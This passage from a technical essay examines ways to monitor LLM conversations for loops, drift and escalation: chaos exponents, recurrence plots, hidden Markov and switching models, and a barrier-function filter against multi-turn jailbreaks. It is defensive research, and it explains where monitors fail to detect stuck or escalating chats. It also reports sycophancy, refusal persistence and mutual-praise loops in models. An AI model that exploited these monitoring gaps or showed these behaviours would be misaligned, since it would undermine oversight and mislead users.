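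They first used Qwen2.5-7B with settings that made it give the same output whenever the input was the same. For each of 12 scenarios, they wrote 20 versions of the text with the same meaning, including 10 rephrasings and 9 changes of formatting. The committees' preferences moved apart over the rounds in nearly all scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed with the wording. The wording usually mattered less when members judged without discussion. Discussion therefore seems to amplify small differences in the text, though not in every scenario.

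Every member received the scenario text again in every round, so the difference in wording persisted beyond the starting point. A lasting difference can produce a positive slope even in a stable system. Suppose each committee moves a tenth of the way towards a fixed opinion in every round. One wording sets that opinion at 0.5 and another at 0.7, and both committees start at 0. The gap between them is 0.05 after round 3 and 0.18 after round 20, and the fitted slope is about 0.06 per round. Yet either committee would return to its path after a disturbance, and the true exponent is ln 0.9, or about −0.11.

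A new wording could realistically make committees separate without any chaos, by shifting the hidden beliefs that anchor their members. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each member of a group as having such a belief, and finds that discussions settle within the range these beliefs span. Shimao and colleagues say that they haven't proved chaos in the mathematical sense, and that λ is only an index of instability.

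In a follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) replayed a committee's discussion exactly, then disturbed the model's activations at a single generated token. They compared tokens that had barely beaten the runner-up with tokens that had won easily. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials with narrow wins (11.8%) and in none of 2,560 trials with clear wins. More than half of these changes came from the largest disturbance, which was as large as the activations themselves.

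The direction of the disturbance also mattered. When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed in the direction they calculated would most reduce the winning token's lead, the text changed in 43.3% of trials. Pushing in the opposite direction changed it in only 2.5%. This supports the account in *Chaos in reason*, in which a hidden difference doesn't affect the text until two tokens are nearly tied.

They then ran 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The text still differed in all 15, but by the paper's count preferences or the decision changed in only four, including three where the decision changed. (The median shift in preferences was above zero, so preferences must have moved at least slightly in eight or more.) The researchers chose these discussions because their text had already changed, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often a small disturbance changes a decision. The results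 do show that a small disturbance can change a decision, even with no sampling noise and no lasting change to the prompt.

### Telling chaos from noise

Shimao and colleagues also ran committees through commercial services at temperature 0, where repeated runs still differed. On a health policy question, λ was 0.022 per round for five copies of GPT-4.1 mini, 0.054 when the copies had assigned roles, and 0.095 when the members were different models without roles. At 0.022 per round, a gap takes about 31 rounds to double, longer than the whole discussion.

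Noise alone can produce slopes of this size. If two committees' preferences drift randomly and independently, the typical gap between them grows with the square root of the number of rounds, even though nothing amplifies small differences. Between rounds 3 and 20 the gap grows by a factor of √(20/3), or 2.6, which gives a fitted slope of about 0.05 per round. Over hundreds of rounds the slope would fall towards zero, but 20 rounds are too few to show this decline. Random drift doesn't explain the mixed committee's slope of 0.095 as easily, though that result comes from only one scenario.

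Several controls help to separate chaos from noise and lasting differences:

- **Exact replay.** Running the same conversation twice without a disturbance should give identical text. If it doesn't, some of the separation comes from noise.
- **A single disturbance.** After the disturbance, both runs should receive the same inputs, so that the altered text or activations are the only difference.
- **Disturbances of several sizes.** In a chaotic system, a smaller initial gap takes longer to grow. At 0.35 per turn, a gap ten times smaller needs ln 10/0.35, or about 6.6, extra turns to reach the same size. If noise is the cause, the initial size hardly matters.
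- **A version without feedback.** If the runs separate just as much when the model can't read its earlier output, the loop isn't amplifying anything.

Both committee studies used exact replay, and the follow-up disturbed each discussion only once. Neither checked whether smaller disturbances take proportionally longer to grow over many rounds, which would be the most direct evidence of exponential growth.

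Positive exponents also don't rule out an attractor. Trajectories in a chaotic attractor stay in one region while moving apart within it. For example, two conversations could both remain in mutual praise but share almost no sentences. To find out whether a harmful pattern is stable, researchers have to disturb the conversation and check whether it returns to the pattern, even if the wording is different.

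Shimao and colleagues also reduced the number of earlier arguments that each member could read from 15 to 3. This lowered λ in all four scenarios they tested, so memory can affect how strongly a group amplifies differences. A shorter memory isn't necessarily safer, because members may lose access to a correction as well as to the false claim it addressed.

### Why a live monitor can't run these tests

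All of these tests compare several runs from the same point, but a live conversation has only one. A monitor could copy the transcript and have the model continue it many times, but this would require a simulated user, who may not react as the real one would.

The test would also take a lot of computation. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a switching rate of 67% from a floor of 35%, a monitor would need about 35 disturbed pairs and 35 undisturbed ones, each run for many turns. This might be practical for an occasional audit, but hardly for every long conversation. Disturbing the original conversation instead would give a single result with no twin to compare it with, and would insert irrelevant or misleading text into someone's chat.

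Developers could run these tests before release to learn which patterns a model returns to and how much text it takes to break them. During a conversation, a monitor has to rely on disturbances that occur naturally, such as a change of subject, and measure how quickly the earlier pattern returns.

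## Recurrence quantification: measuring how a conversation repeats itself

Recurrence quantification works on a single run of a conversation, which is all a live monitor has. It checks every pair of turns for similarity, then measures the patterns that the matches form. These measurements can distinguish a conversation that sometimes returns to an old subject from one that cycles through the same few messages or has stopped changing.

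### The recurrence matrix

The method starts from a matrix, a square grid with one row and one column for every turn:

R(i,j) = 1 if d(x(i), x(j)) < ε, and 0 otherwise

Here x(i) is the measured state at turn i, such as an embedding, and d is a distance, such as 1 minus cosine similarity. The researcher chooses the threshold ε. A recurrence plot shows this grid with a dot wherever R is 1. The main diagonal is always full because every turn matches itself, and the two halves of the grid are mirror images because d is symmetric. The examples below therefore count each pair of different turns once, which gives 28 pairs for eight turns.

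Suppose that each letter stands for one kind of turn, such as a greeting or an apology, and that two turns match if they have the same letter. In the sequence ABCDCDCD, all the matches fall in this part of the grid:

| | Turn 5 (C) | Turn 6 (D) | Turn 7 (C) | Turn 8 (D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn 3 (C) | ● | | ● | |
| Turn 4 (D) | | ● | | ● |
| Turn 5 (C) | | | ● | |
| Turn 6 (D) | | | | ● |

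The dots form two diagonal lines, one of length four and one of length two. A diagonal line means a stretch of the conversation repeats in the same order. The longer line comes from turns 3 to 6 matching turns 5 to 8 one by one. A vertical line would mean one turn matches several consecutive turns, so the conversation has hardly changed.

The standard measures count these dots and lines:

- **Recurrence rate** is the share of all pairs that match. It shows how often the conversation returns to earlier states, in any order.
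- **Determinism** is the share of matches that lie on diagonal lines of at least some minimum length, usually two. If P(l) is the number of diagonal lines of length l, determinism is the sum of l·P(l) over the lines that are long enough, divided by the same sum over all lines. A high value means that the conversation repeats whole sequences.
- **Line-length entropy** is −Σ p(l) ln p(l), where p(l) is the share of those diagonal lines that have length l. It is 0 if all the repeated sequences are equally long, and rises as their lengths become more varied.
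- **Laminarity** is the share of matches on vertical lines of at least the minimum length. A high value means that the conversation tends to stay where it is.
- **Trapping time** is the average length of those vertical lines, which indicates how many turns the conversation stays in one state.

Three short conversations show how the measures differ:

| Sequence | Matching pairs | Determinism | Line-length entropy | Laminarity | Trapping time |
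| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABCADBEC | 3 of 28 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| ABCDCDCD | 6 of 28 | 100% | 0.69 | 0% | – |
| ABCDDDDD | 10 of 28 | 90% | 1.10 | 90% | 3 |

The first conversation returns to A, B and C, but other turns come between them the second time, so its three dots are isolated. The second is a two-step loop. The third is stuck, and its dots form one solid block. Determinism is high for both the loop and the stuck conversation, so one needs laminarity to tell them apart. (In the full grid, including the main diagonal, every column of the block has five dots, and the trapping time is 5.)

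The stuck conversation is simpler than the loop but has higher entropy, because a solid block contains diagonal lines of several lengths. High entropy therefore doesn't always mean that a conversation has a rich structure.

Neighbouring turns may also match just because a conversation moves slowly. A **Theiler window** of w turns removes this effect by ignoring pairs fewer than w turns apart. But the window can hide short loops. With w = 3, only two of the two-step loop's six matches remain.

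### From physics to dialogue

In *Recurrence Plots of Dynamical Systems*, Eckmann, Oliffson Kamphorst and Ruelle (1987) introduced the recurrence plot as a way to check whether a system's behaviour stays the same over time. Their examples had 20,000 points or more. They widened the circle around each point until it contained at least ten others, rather than using one threshold for all points. They noticed that slow drift makes the plot paler away from the main diagonal, and that diagonal lines are shorter when nearby trajectories separate faster.

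Randomly chosen points produce some diagonal lines, although Eckmann and colleagues wrote that they would produce none. If matches fall at random on 10% of the grid, a given match has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance of having at least one neighbour on its diagonal. A determinism of 19% at that recurrence rate is therefore no evidence of repeated sequences.

Other researchers developed ways to measure the lines during the 1990s and early 2000s. *Recurrence Plots for the Analysis of Complex Systems* (Marwan, Romano and colleagues, 2007) reviews these measures at length. It also covers cross-recurrence, which compares two trajectories, such as those of two speakers in a conversation, instead of one trajectory with itself.

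Suppose a user's messages are about subjects A, B, C, D and E, and the chatbot's replies are about B, C, D, E and F. No reply matches the message it answers, but every reply except the last matches the user's next message, so the user is taking up subjects the chatbot introduced. Marwan and colleagues measure this kind of lead by subtracting the match rate at a delay of −τ from the rate at a delay of τ and halving the result. Here, with τ equal to one exchange, the result is (100% − 0%)/2, or 50 percentage points, with the chatbot leading.

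Applying this measure to logs of delusional conversations could show whether the user or the chatbot tends to make new grand claims first. But one can go first without influencing the other. If the two were working through a recipe, the chatbot might mention each step first only because the recipe lists it next.

Researchers used these methods on human language long before chatbots. *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (Dale, Duran and Coco, 2018) traces the first use on text to Orsucci and colleagues' study of poems. Dale and Spivey then applied cross-recurrence to conversations between children and their caregivers to measure how much they coordinate their sentence structure. Angus and colleagues developed conceptual recurrence plots, which compare turns by the concepts they contain, so two speakers' turns can match even when their words differ.

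Dale and colleagues also showed that for exact word matches, the main measures reduce to statistics that linguists already used. A word that occurs f times produces f(f − 1)/2 matching pairs, so the recurrence rate depends only on word counts. Determinism depends on which n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) repeat, with each match counted only in the longest repeated sequence that contains it. In 1,000 artificial strings, determinism was also higher for strings that could be compressed more. The reader who compressed the LessWrong transcripts was therefore measuring something close to determinism.

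Counting repeated phrases gives the same information about verbatim repetition as a recurrence plot of the text, so a monitor looking for verbatim repetition doesn't need dynamical systems theory. A recurrence plot of embeddings can also reveal repetition in different words, which phrase counts can miss. Wang and colleagues found paraphrase cycles using a grid of distances that is essentially a recurrence plot without a threshold.

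### A hundred rounds of models writing to each other

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) applied the method to groups of three models that wrote for 100 rounds. The models had no memory between rounds, but they could send messages and save text in a shared store. The software gradually scrambled the letters and digits of old text and deleted it after about 16 rounds. The prompts told each model only that it was curious and creative and should explore, play and continue its work. Five runs used two copies of a Kimi model and one Gemini model, and five used one Claude, one Kimi and one Gemini model.

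Each run produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about as much as a novel. Jones and Hauert analysed the text as follows:

1. They cut it into chunks of 1,000 characters and embedded each chunk.
2. They set the threshold so that the recurrence rate was always 0.1, with a Theiler window of 3 and a minimum line length of 2.
3. They calculated the measures for 100 randomly placed blocks of 500 consecutive chunks, so that texts of different lengths were comparable.
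4. They did the same for popular classics and little-read books from Project Gutenberg, an online library.

The models' text had higher determinism and line-length entropy than the human books, and its longest diagonal lines were much longer. Jones and Hauert also compared each run with 100 shuffled versions of itself. Even at delays of more than 15 rounds, when the original text was gone or unreadable, all ten runs had more ordered repetition than the shuffled versions. Some invented names lasted for almost an entire run. These results are good evidence that the models preserved material by reading it and writing it out again.

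The comparison with books is harder to interpret because some groups filled in the same template every round, with headings such as "overview", "reflection" and "status". If chunks under the same heading have similar embeddings, the template alone produces long diagonal lines. Novelists have no reason to write this way, so minutes of weekly meetings might be a fairer human comparison.

A text that is stuck on one point can also have high determinism and high entropy. With a Theiler window of 3, twenty near-identical chunks in a row produce diagonal lines of every length from 2 to 17 and an entropy of ln 16, or about 2.8. The paper doesn't report laminarity, which would help to distinguish a stuck text from one that repeats a sequence of different chunks. The random blocks also overlap heavily in the shorter runs. The shortest run has about 530 chunks, so any two of its 500-chunk blocks share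 at least 94% of their text, and the 100 blocks provide little more information than one.

Jones and Hauert treat repetition as a sign of coherence and even of culture, while a monitor might flag the same numbers as signs of a loop. The measures can't show which interpretation is right.

The method also had far more data here than it would in most chats. Even among the heavy users whom Moore and colleagues studied, the median conversation had only 14 messages. A monitor could get more points by cutting long replies into chunks, but 500 chunks of 1,000 characters each would still require 500,000 characters of text. Chunks from the same reply tend to resemble each other, so they add less information than separate turns.

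### Choosing a threshold

The hardest choice, which the letter examples avoid, is how similar two turns must be to count as a match. In the loop ABCDCDCD, suppose the speaker words turn 6 a little differently, so it no longer matches turns 4 and 8. The number of matches drops from six to four, the long diagonal line breaks into two isolated dots, and determinism falls from 100% to 50%, even though the conversation is as much of a loop as before.

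*How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* (Marwan, 2010) lists several rules of thumb for choosing the threshold, such as keeping it below 10% of the largest distance between states or choosing a value that gives a recurrence rate of about 1%. None of these rules works for every problem, and Marwan recommends checking whether the results change when the threshold does.

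Fixing the recurrence rate, as Jones and Hauert did, makes texts from different encoders and subjects easier to compare. But it's a poor choice for an alarm, because if 10% of pairs always count as matches, the recurrence rate can't rise when a conversation gets stuck. Even if no turn resembles another, the most similar 10% of pairs will still count as matches. An alarm needs a fixed threshold for what counts as a match, which developers could set in advance using healthy conversations.

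The baseline conversations should come from the model the alarm will monitor. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) found that text from GPT models repeats sequences differently from human writing, and that the difference varies with model size. A baseline from novels, or even from a smaller model of the same family, could therefore be misleading.

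### Short conversations and moving windows

In a short conversation, a small difference in the matches can change the measures sharply. A 14-message conversation has 91 pairs, so a recurrence rate of 10% gives about nine matches. If two of those matches happen to form a line, determinism rises by 22 percentage points.

Recalculating determinism after every turn shows the same problem. In ABCDCDCD, it is 0% after turn 5, 100% after turn 6, 75% after turn 7 and 100% after turn 8. It drops at turn 7 because the match between turns 3 and 7 is isolated until turn 8 extends it into a line. An alarm set at 80% would sound at turn 6, stop at turn 7 and sound again at turn 8, even though the speakers kept repeating the same two messages.

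Determinism values are steadier in longer series, but they can still vary widely. Marwan divided 1,000 points from a random process with some memory into four windows of 250 and found determinism values of 0.62, 0.74, 0.48 and 0.79. The rule that generated the data never changed, so a monitor that treated the jump from 0.48 to 0.79 as a warning would have raised a false alarm. A process can also have a substantial determinism value without being deterministic. One example of the same kind of process scored 0.6 at a recurrence rate of 0.1 even though random noise entered at every step.

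Windows can also make an alarm seem earlier than it is. Suppose a loop begins at turn 50, and the window from turn 31 to turn 60 is the first to contain enough of it to raise an alarm. If a researcher plots the result at turn 31, where the window starts, the alarm appears to come 19 turns before the loop, but a live monitor couldn't have raised it until turn 60, ten turns after the loop began. Marwan warns about this mistake and suggests plotting each result at the end of its window when timing matters.

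Even with correct timing, recurrence can reveal a loop only after something has repeated, so it cannot predict one. In the two-step example, the first diagonal line appears at turn 6, when the speakers complete their second cycle. An alarm at that point may be early enough if the harm builds up over 50 more turns.

### What shuffling can test

Researchers often test whether repetition exceeds chance by comparing the data with surrogates, artificial versions that keep some properties of the original and destroy others. The simplest surrogate is a shuffled transcript, which has the same turns in random order and therefore the same recurrence rate.

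The test can be computed exactly for the loop ABCDCDCD, whose letters have 1,120 different orders. Only 12 of these (1.1%) produce a diagonal line of length four or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the loop's longest line.

The same test fails for conversations that are stuck. ABCDDDDD has 336 distinct orders, and 24 of them (7.1%) keep the five Ds together, which produces an equally long line. The result isn't significant by the usual 5% standard. A completely collapsed conversation, DDDDDDDD, is identical to all its shuffled versions, so the test can never detect it. An alarm based on shuffling would become less sensitive as the collapse became more complete.

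Shuffling can also flag healthy conversations. In AAABBBCC, the speakers finish each subject before starting the next. Only 6 of the 560 possible orders (1.1%) keep all three subjects together, so this conversation looks as unusual as the loop. The test detects meaningful order, which almost any sensible conversation has. Jones and Hauert's shuffled versions have the same limitation, since a repeated template would also score higher than them.

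Other surrogates preserve more of the original conversation. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) treats the emotions of a user and a chatbot as two series and compares real pairs with random pairs drawn from different conversations. It aligns the series by stretching time instead of using recurrence, but random pairing is also a better baseline for cross-recurrence than shuffling because it preserves how each speaker changes over a conversation. However, real partners also share a subject, so both may sound sad because they are discussing a funeral, without either mirroring the other.

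Combining many conversations in one analysis can make differences between users look like feedback, as with Moore and colleagues' ratios. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) studied how often users check or challenge what a model tells them. Across all conversations, users who had just done so were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do it again in the next exchange. In comparisons within the same conversation, the difference was −2.9 points, and it was close to zero for conversations with at least five exchanges. Most of the apparent repetition therefore came from differences between conversations. A high recurrence rate could also come from a cautious user or a narrow task, even if no turn made a similar one more likely.

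For an alarm, the most useful baseline is probably a set of healthy conversations of the same length, on the same kind of task and with the same model. Comparing against these tests whether the conversation repeats itself more than usual, rather than whether it differs from random order.

### Refrains, checklists and code

Healthy text can be very repetitive. Dale and colleagues measured recurrence in 5,000-word extracts from 6,408 books in 20 categories. Fairy tales had the highest average determinism, at 6.2%, and their longest repeated sequence averaged 14 words, compared with about 7 for most adult fiction. The text with the highest determinism of all was *A Kindergarten Story*, a children's book from 1906. (These percentages are low because the analysis required exact words, so they aren't comparable with values from embeddings.)

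Poetry had the lowest average determinism, 4.3%, but its repeated sequences were long, at about 11 words, perhaps because of refrains. An alarm based on the longest repeated sequence would therefore flag far more poems than one based on determinism. The kind of text explained only 13% of the variation in determinism, so setting a separate threshold for each kind would help only a little.

Chat models add their own forms of repetition. In Jaca and colleagues' recurrence plots of a model's activations, numbered suggestions and repeated templates produced stripes and grids. A safety checklist with the same three questions for every machine would also produce them, as would a program with a similar test for each function. Even an ordinary interview has a determinism of 100% if the letters stand for "question" and "answer", because its sequence is QAQAQAQA.

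A monitor could reduce such false alarms by removing fixed headings and code before embedding the text, or by comparing each speaker only with their own earlier turns. It could also check for progress, since a checklist moves on to a new machine each time, while two models that keep thanking each other add nothing new. But embeddings may miss the details that show progress, such as a changed number or name, so this check would need another source of information.

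Recurrence can also miss harmful conversations, and this error is just as important. Some harmful conversations escalate without returning to earlier states, for example when a user and a chatbot add a new element to a delusion in every message, so recurrence may stay low until the pattern is well established. Mythos Preview's stories in reply to "hi" were harmless, but they show how this can happen. Only the last stage, when the replies had shrunk to a few symbols, would produce a solid block in a recurrence plot.

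No one appears to have published a test of recurrence quantification as a live alarm for language model chats. The existing studies analyse finished texts, and none reports how many turns of warning the measures would give or how often they would flag a healthy chat. A proper test would fix the threshold and window in advance, use only the turns available at each moment, and include many healthy chats that contain checklists, code or song lyrics. It should also compare the method with counting repeated phrases, which takes less compute and may catch many of the same loops.

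## State-space models: fitting an equation to how a conversation moves

Unlike recurrence measures, which describe where a conversation has been, a fitted equation can also predict where it is going. Researchers use logs of many turns to estimate a rule that maps each state to the next, then use it to find the attractors. A state-space model does this for a state that can't be observed directly. One equation describes how the hidden state changes each turn, and another describes how it produces the measurements, such as embeddings.

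### One number and one rule

Let d(t) be how far a conversation has drifted from its purpose at turn t. The simplest useful rule is

d(t+1) = a·d(t) + c + noise

where a is the share of the drift that carries over to the next turn and c is the new drift that each turn adds. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, a conversation that starts at 0 moves through 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30 and settles around c/(1 − a), or 0.5, where each turn adds as much drift as it removes. If something pushes the drift up to 0.9, the excess of 0.4 shrinks to 0.32, 0.26 and 0.20. It halves in ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about three turns.

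The value of a determines the long-run behaviour:

| a | What happens after a disturbance |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | The drift runs away |
| Exactly 1 | The disturbance never fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | The drift returns gradually |
| 0 | The drift returns at once, because each turn is independent of the last |
| Between −1 and 0 | The drift overshoots, alternating above and below its resting level as it settles |
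| Below −1 | The drift alternates in wider and wider swings |

When a is 1 and c is 0, the conversation follows a random walk whose spread keeps growing. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) contrasts this with a process that has a restoring pull, whose spread stays limited. As a approaches 1 from below, the spread and the similarity between successive turns increase, which is why some monitoring methods track variance and autocorrelation.

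*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a continuous-time version for AI agents. Drift builds up at a rate α, a recovery mechanism removes it at a rate of γ times its size, and average drift settles at α/γ. The paper defines γ as positive, which guarantees that average drift settles. Data are needed to test whether real conversations are pulled back in this way.

### Does drift only accumulate?

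People often assume that a long conversation wanders further and further from its original purpose. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested this. At each turn, they compared the next-token probabilities of a tested model with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

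where q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y and p(y) is the reference model's. If both models give the same probabilities, D is 0. If the tested model gives two tokens 90% and 10% while the reference gives them 50% each, D is 0.37.

Their recurrence model is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is the systematic change, η is limited noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g lowers high values and raises low ones, the divergence hovers around an equilibrium, and regular reminders lower that equilibrium. The paper also derives a limit on the distance from equilibrium, but this limit can become negative when reminders are stronger than the noise, which is impossible for a distance. The model is therefore more useful as a description than as a proof.

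The experiments used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In an eight-turn rewriting task, the models had to produce exactly three bullet points in a formal tone and 100–200 words, while the user asked for a more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, and so on. In the other task, from τ-bench, the models played shop or airline customers with a fixed goal. Reminders restated the goal at turns 3 and 6 of the rewriting task and at turns 4 and 7 of the customer task.

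The divergence fluctuated within a band in both tasks instead of growing steadily. In the customer task, reminders lowered the average divergence by 6–12%. A judge model's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the Llama models' divergence as 0.2 to 0.4 instead of about 6, without explaining the different scale.)

To estimate the equilibria, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, D(t+1) − D(t) = k + b·D(t). The equilibrium is −k/b, and the carry-over a in the simple rule equals 1 + b. They read a negative b as evidence of a restoring force:

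| Model | Reminders | b | a = 1 + b | Estimated equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 70B | no | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 70B | yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 8B | no | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 8B | yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

But repeated rolls of a die would give a similar slope. After a 6, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a 1 it is 2.5 higher, so b is exactly −1 even though nothing pulls the rolls toward their average. The line fitted to the die rolls would explain 50% of the variation in the changes, and the lines for GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama without reminders explain 49%. These results are consistent with a process in which each turn's divergence depends on that turn's instruction and hardly at all on the previous turn's divergence.

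Each line also appears to be fitted to only seven data points, the changes between eight turns. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they would be for seven points. Taken literally, the last row describes an unstable equilibrium, where a deviation of 1 above becomes 1.4 below, then 2.1 above, then 3.0 below. The larger Llama's equilibrium rose slightly with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

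The study is still good evidence that drift doesn't have to accumulate, since it didn't over about eight turns of these tasks. But the study doesn't show that drift stays bounded in longer conversations, and *ContextEcho* found models that started to drift only after tens of steps. The measure can also miss drift that both models share, because the reference model reads the same history. If a conversation has turned into flattery and both models would continue it in the same way, the divergence is close to zero.

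### Sticky and absorbing regimes

The simple rule has at most one resting level when a isn't 1, but a conversation may have both a healthy pattern and a harmful one. One way to allow for this is to label every turn with a regime and count how often each regime follows each other one. The result is the transition matrix of a Markov chain. For example:

| | Next turn healthy | Next turn stuck |
| --- | --- | --- |
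| Healthy now | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stuck now | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The stuck regime is sticky because a conversation in it has a 90% chance of staying there each turn. A visit lasts 1/(1 − 0.90), or 10 turns, on average, and conversations spend a sixth of their time there in the long run. If the bottom row were 0 and 1, the regime would be absorbing. About 64% of conversations that started healthy would then be stuck after 50 turns, and eventually all of them would be. You can't prove from a log that a regime is absorbing, though. Thirty stuck turns without an escape are compatible with an escape rate of nearly 10% per turn.

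A behaviour can have a high probability of staying simply because it is common. A better measure of memory is the sum of the two diagonal entries minus 1, which is 0.88 here. It equals the chance of being stuck after a stuck turn minus the chance of being stuck after a healthy turn, and it plays the same role as *a* in the simple rule.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test whether a model's past behaviour traps it. They studied hallucination (false answers), refusal and sycophancy in three open models, with two sets of questions for each behaviour. For every model and set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 alternating user and model turns, placing similar questions next to each other. Averaged over the models, the carry-over was 0.57–0.59 for refusal, 0.14–0.33 for sycophancy and 0.12–0.13 for hallucination. Even for refusal, one turn's influence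 halves in about 1.3 turns.

On one set of questions, a hallucination followed another 74% of the time, which Simhi and colleagues count as strong carry-over from one answer to the next. But a hallucination also followed a correct answer 62% of the time, so the difficulty of the questions explains most of the 74%.

Neighbouring questions were similar, so a model might refuse several in a row because they were all dangerous. Shuffling the questions greatly weakened the carry-over for refusal. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a change of topic weakens the influence of history, but shuffling also separates similar questions. They therefore ran a fairer test on one Llama model, comparing answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The carry-over was then 0.17 and 0.05 for refusal, 0.20 and 0.13 for sycophancy, and 0.03 for both hallucination sets. The test used a selected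 set of questions, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that much of the apparent persistence came from the similarity of neighbouring questions.

The paper's "geometric trap" refers to the model's activations. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations for turns with and without a behaviour and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34–67° for refusal but only 6–14° for hallucination. Across all models and question sets, larger angles went with stronger carry-over (rank correlation 0.78). But when the researchers shuffled the questions, the carry-over weakened while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle can't trap a conversation by itself.

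GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had carry-overs between about 0 and 0.4 on the sycophancy and hallucination questions. In the open models, behaviour two and three turns back also had some influence on the current turn, so a Markov chain that uses only the latest label omits part of the state.

### When nobody can see the regime

A hidden Markov model infers the unknown regime from measurements. Suppose successive replies are very similar in 80% of stuck turns and 20% of healthy ones, and a monitor starts with a 10% probability that the conversation is stuck. The monitor applies the transition matrix above, which gives 10.8%. If it then sees a very similar reply, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.108 × 0.8/(0.108 × 0.8 + 0.892 × 0.2), or 33%. A second similar reply raises it to 64% and a third to 85%. This calculation takes little compute and uses only past turns, so it suits a live monitor.

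However, the inferred regimes depend on the type of model. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) applied two versions of a hidden Markov model to the same 57 medical consultations. Emotional regimes lasted 3.0 utterances on average in the ordinary version and 9.7 in a "sticky" version, which favours staying in the same regime. A long stay in one regime may therefore partly reflect the researcher's choice of model. The paper compares both figures with a duration of 1.0 for random labels, but this baseline is too low, because even two equally likely labels assigned at random would form runs averaging two utterances.

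A switching linear system models both switches between regimes and movement within each one. Each regime z has its own version of the simple rule, x(t+1) = A(z)·x(t) + b(z) + noise, where x is now a list of numbers and A(z) is a matrix. A regime describes an attractor only if conversations tend to stay in it and its rule pulls trajectories together. If conversations tend to stay in a regime whose rule pushes trajectories apart, the regime could describe escalation.

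In a basic switching linear dynamical system, the chance of switching depends on the current regime but not on the position within it. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) lets it depend on the position too. This is more realistic for conversations, since an already effusive exchange is probably more likely to tip into mutual praise than a curt one. It also lets the model represent a boundary between basins.

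### Switching rules in a model's reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switching linear system to eight open models as they reasoned through benchmark questions. They recorded the activations after each sentence and kept the 40 directions with the most variation, which accounted for about half of the total. A single linear rule predicted 51% of the variation in the next state. With four regimes, each with its own linear rule, the figure rose to 68% or 74%, as the paper gives both numbers. Removing the dependence on the current state lowered the figure to 35%, so the position within a regime helps predict the next state.

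The four regimes may not be attractors. The 9,800 reasoning chains contained about 40,000 steps between sentences, or about four per chain, which is too few to show where a chain settles. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded small steps as jitter, but steps get smaller as a trajectory approaches a fixed point, so this filter could remove the evidence of settling.

The method in the paper's appendix calculates the regime probabilities from the whole chain, including later sentences. If the prediction test used those probabilities, its accuracy overstates what a live monitor could achieve. The rules transferred poorly between models. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on maths problems predicted 73% of the variation for the same model and task, 65% for the same model on another task, and 37–48% for Mistral-7B. A monitor would probably need new rules for each model.

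A second experiment more closely resembles a harmful conversation. Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 3,000 chains of roughly 50 sentences from two models and inserted misleading prompts into some of them. They measured how likely each model was to call a false claim true. In most chains, this probability either stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1, so they fitted three regimes, for rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it. The fitted system predicted whether a chain would end in rejection or acceptance with 85–88% accuracy, compared with 65–68% for a standard neural network.

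The result is promising, but the paper doesn't report how many sentences the system had seen before it made the prediction. A correct prediction would be a useful warning at sentence 10 but hardly at sentence 49. The shifts also followed deliberate prompts, and simulated shifts needed similar pushes, so the experiment shows how models respond when pushed rather than how they drift on their own.

### A barrier around the safe states

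A fitted rule can also help prevent harm. In control engineering, a barrier function marks a set of states that a system can't leave once it is inside. Suppose we add a user's push u to the simple rule, so that d(t+1) = 0.8·d(t) + 0.1 + u, and that drift above 0.9 is harmful. If no push exceeds 0.05, a conversation at 0.9 can reach at most 0.87 on the next turn, so a conversation that starts below 0.9 stays below it.

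If pushes can be as large as 0.2, a series of pushes that size eventually takes any conversation over the limit, so a filter has to block some messages. A push of 0.2 moves a conversation from 0.5 to 0.7, which is under the limit, but it would move one from 0.9 to 1.02, which is over. A message that is acceptable early in a conversation can therefore be unacceptable later.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a filter of this kind against users who try to lead a model step by step into giving harmful answers. Neural networks learned the two equations of a state-space model,

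x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k)) and z(k) = g(x(k), u(k))

where u(k) is the embedding of the user's message, z(k) is the embedding of the reply and x(k) is the hidden state. Another network, h(x, u), estimates the probability of an unsafe reply minus that of the most likely safe rating. The barrier function is

φ(x) = max h(x, u) + η

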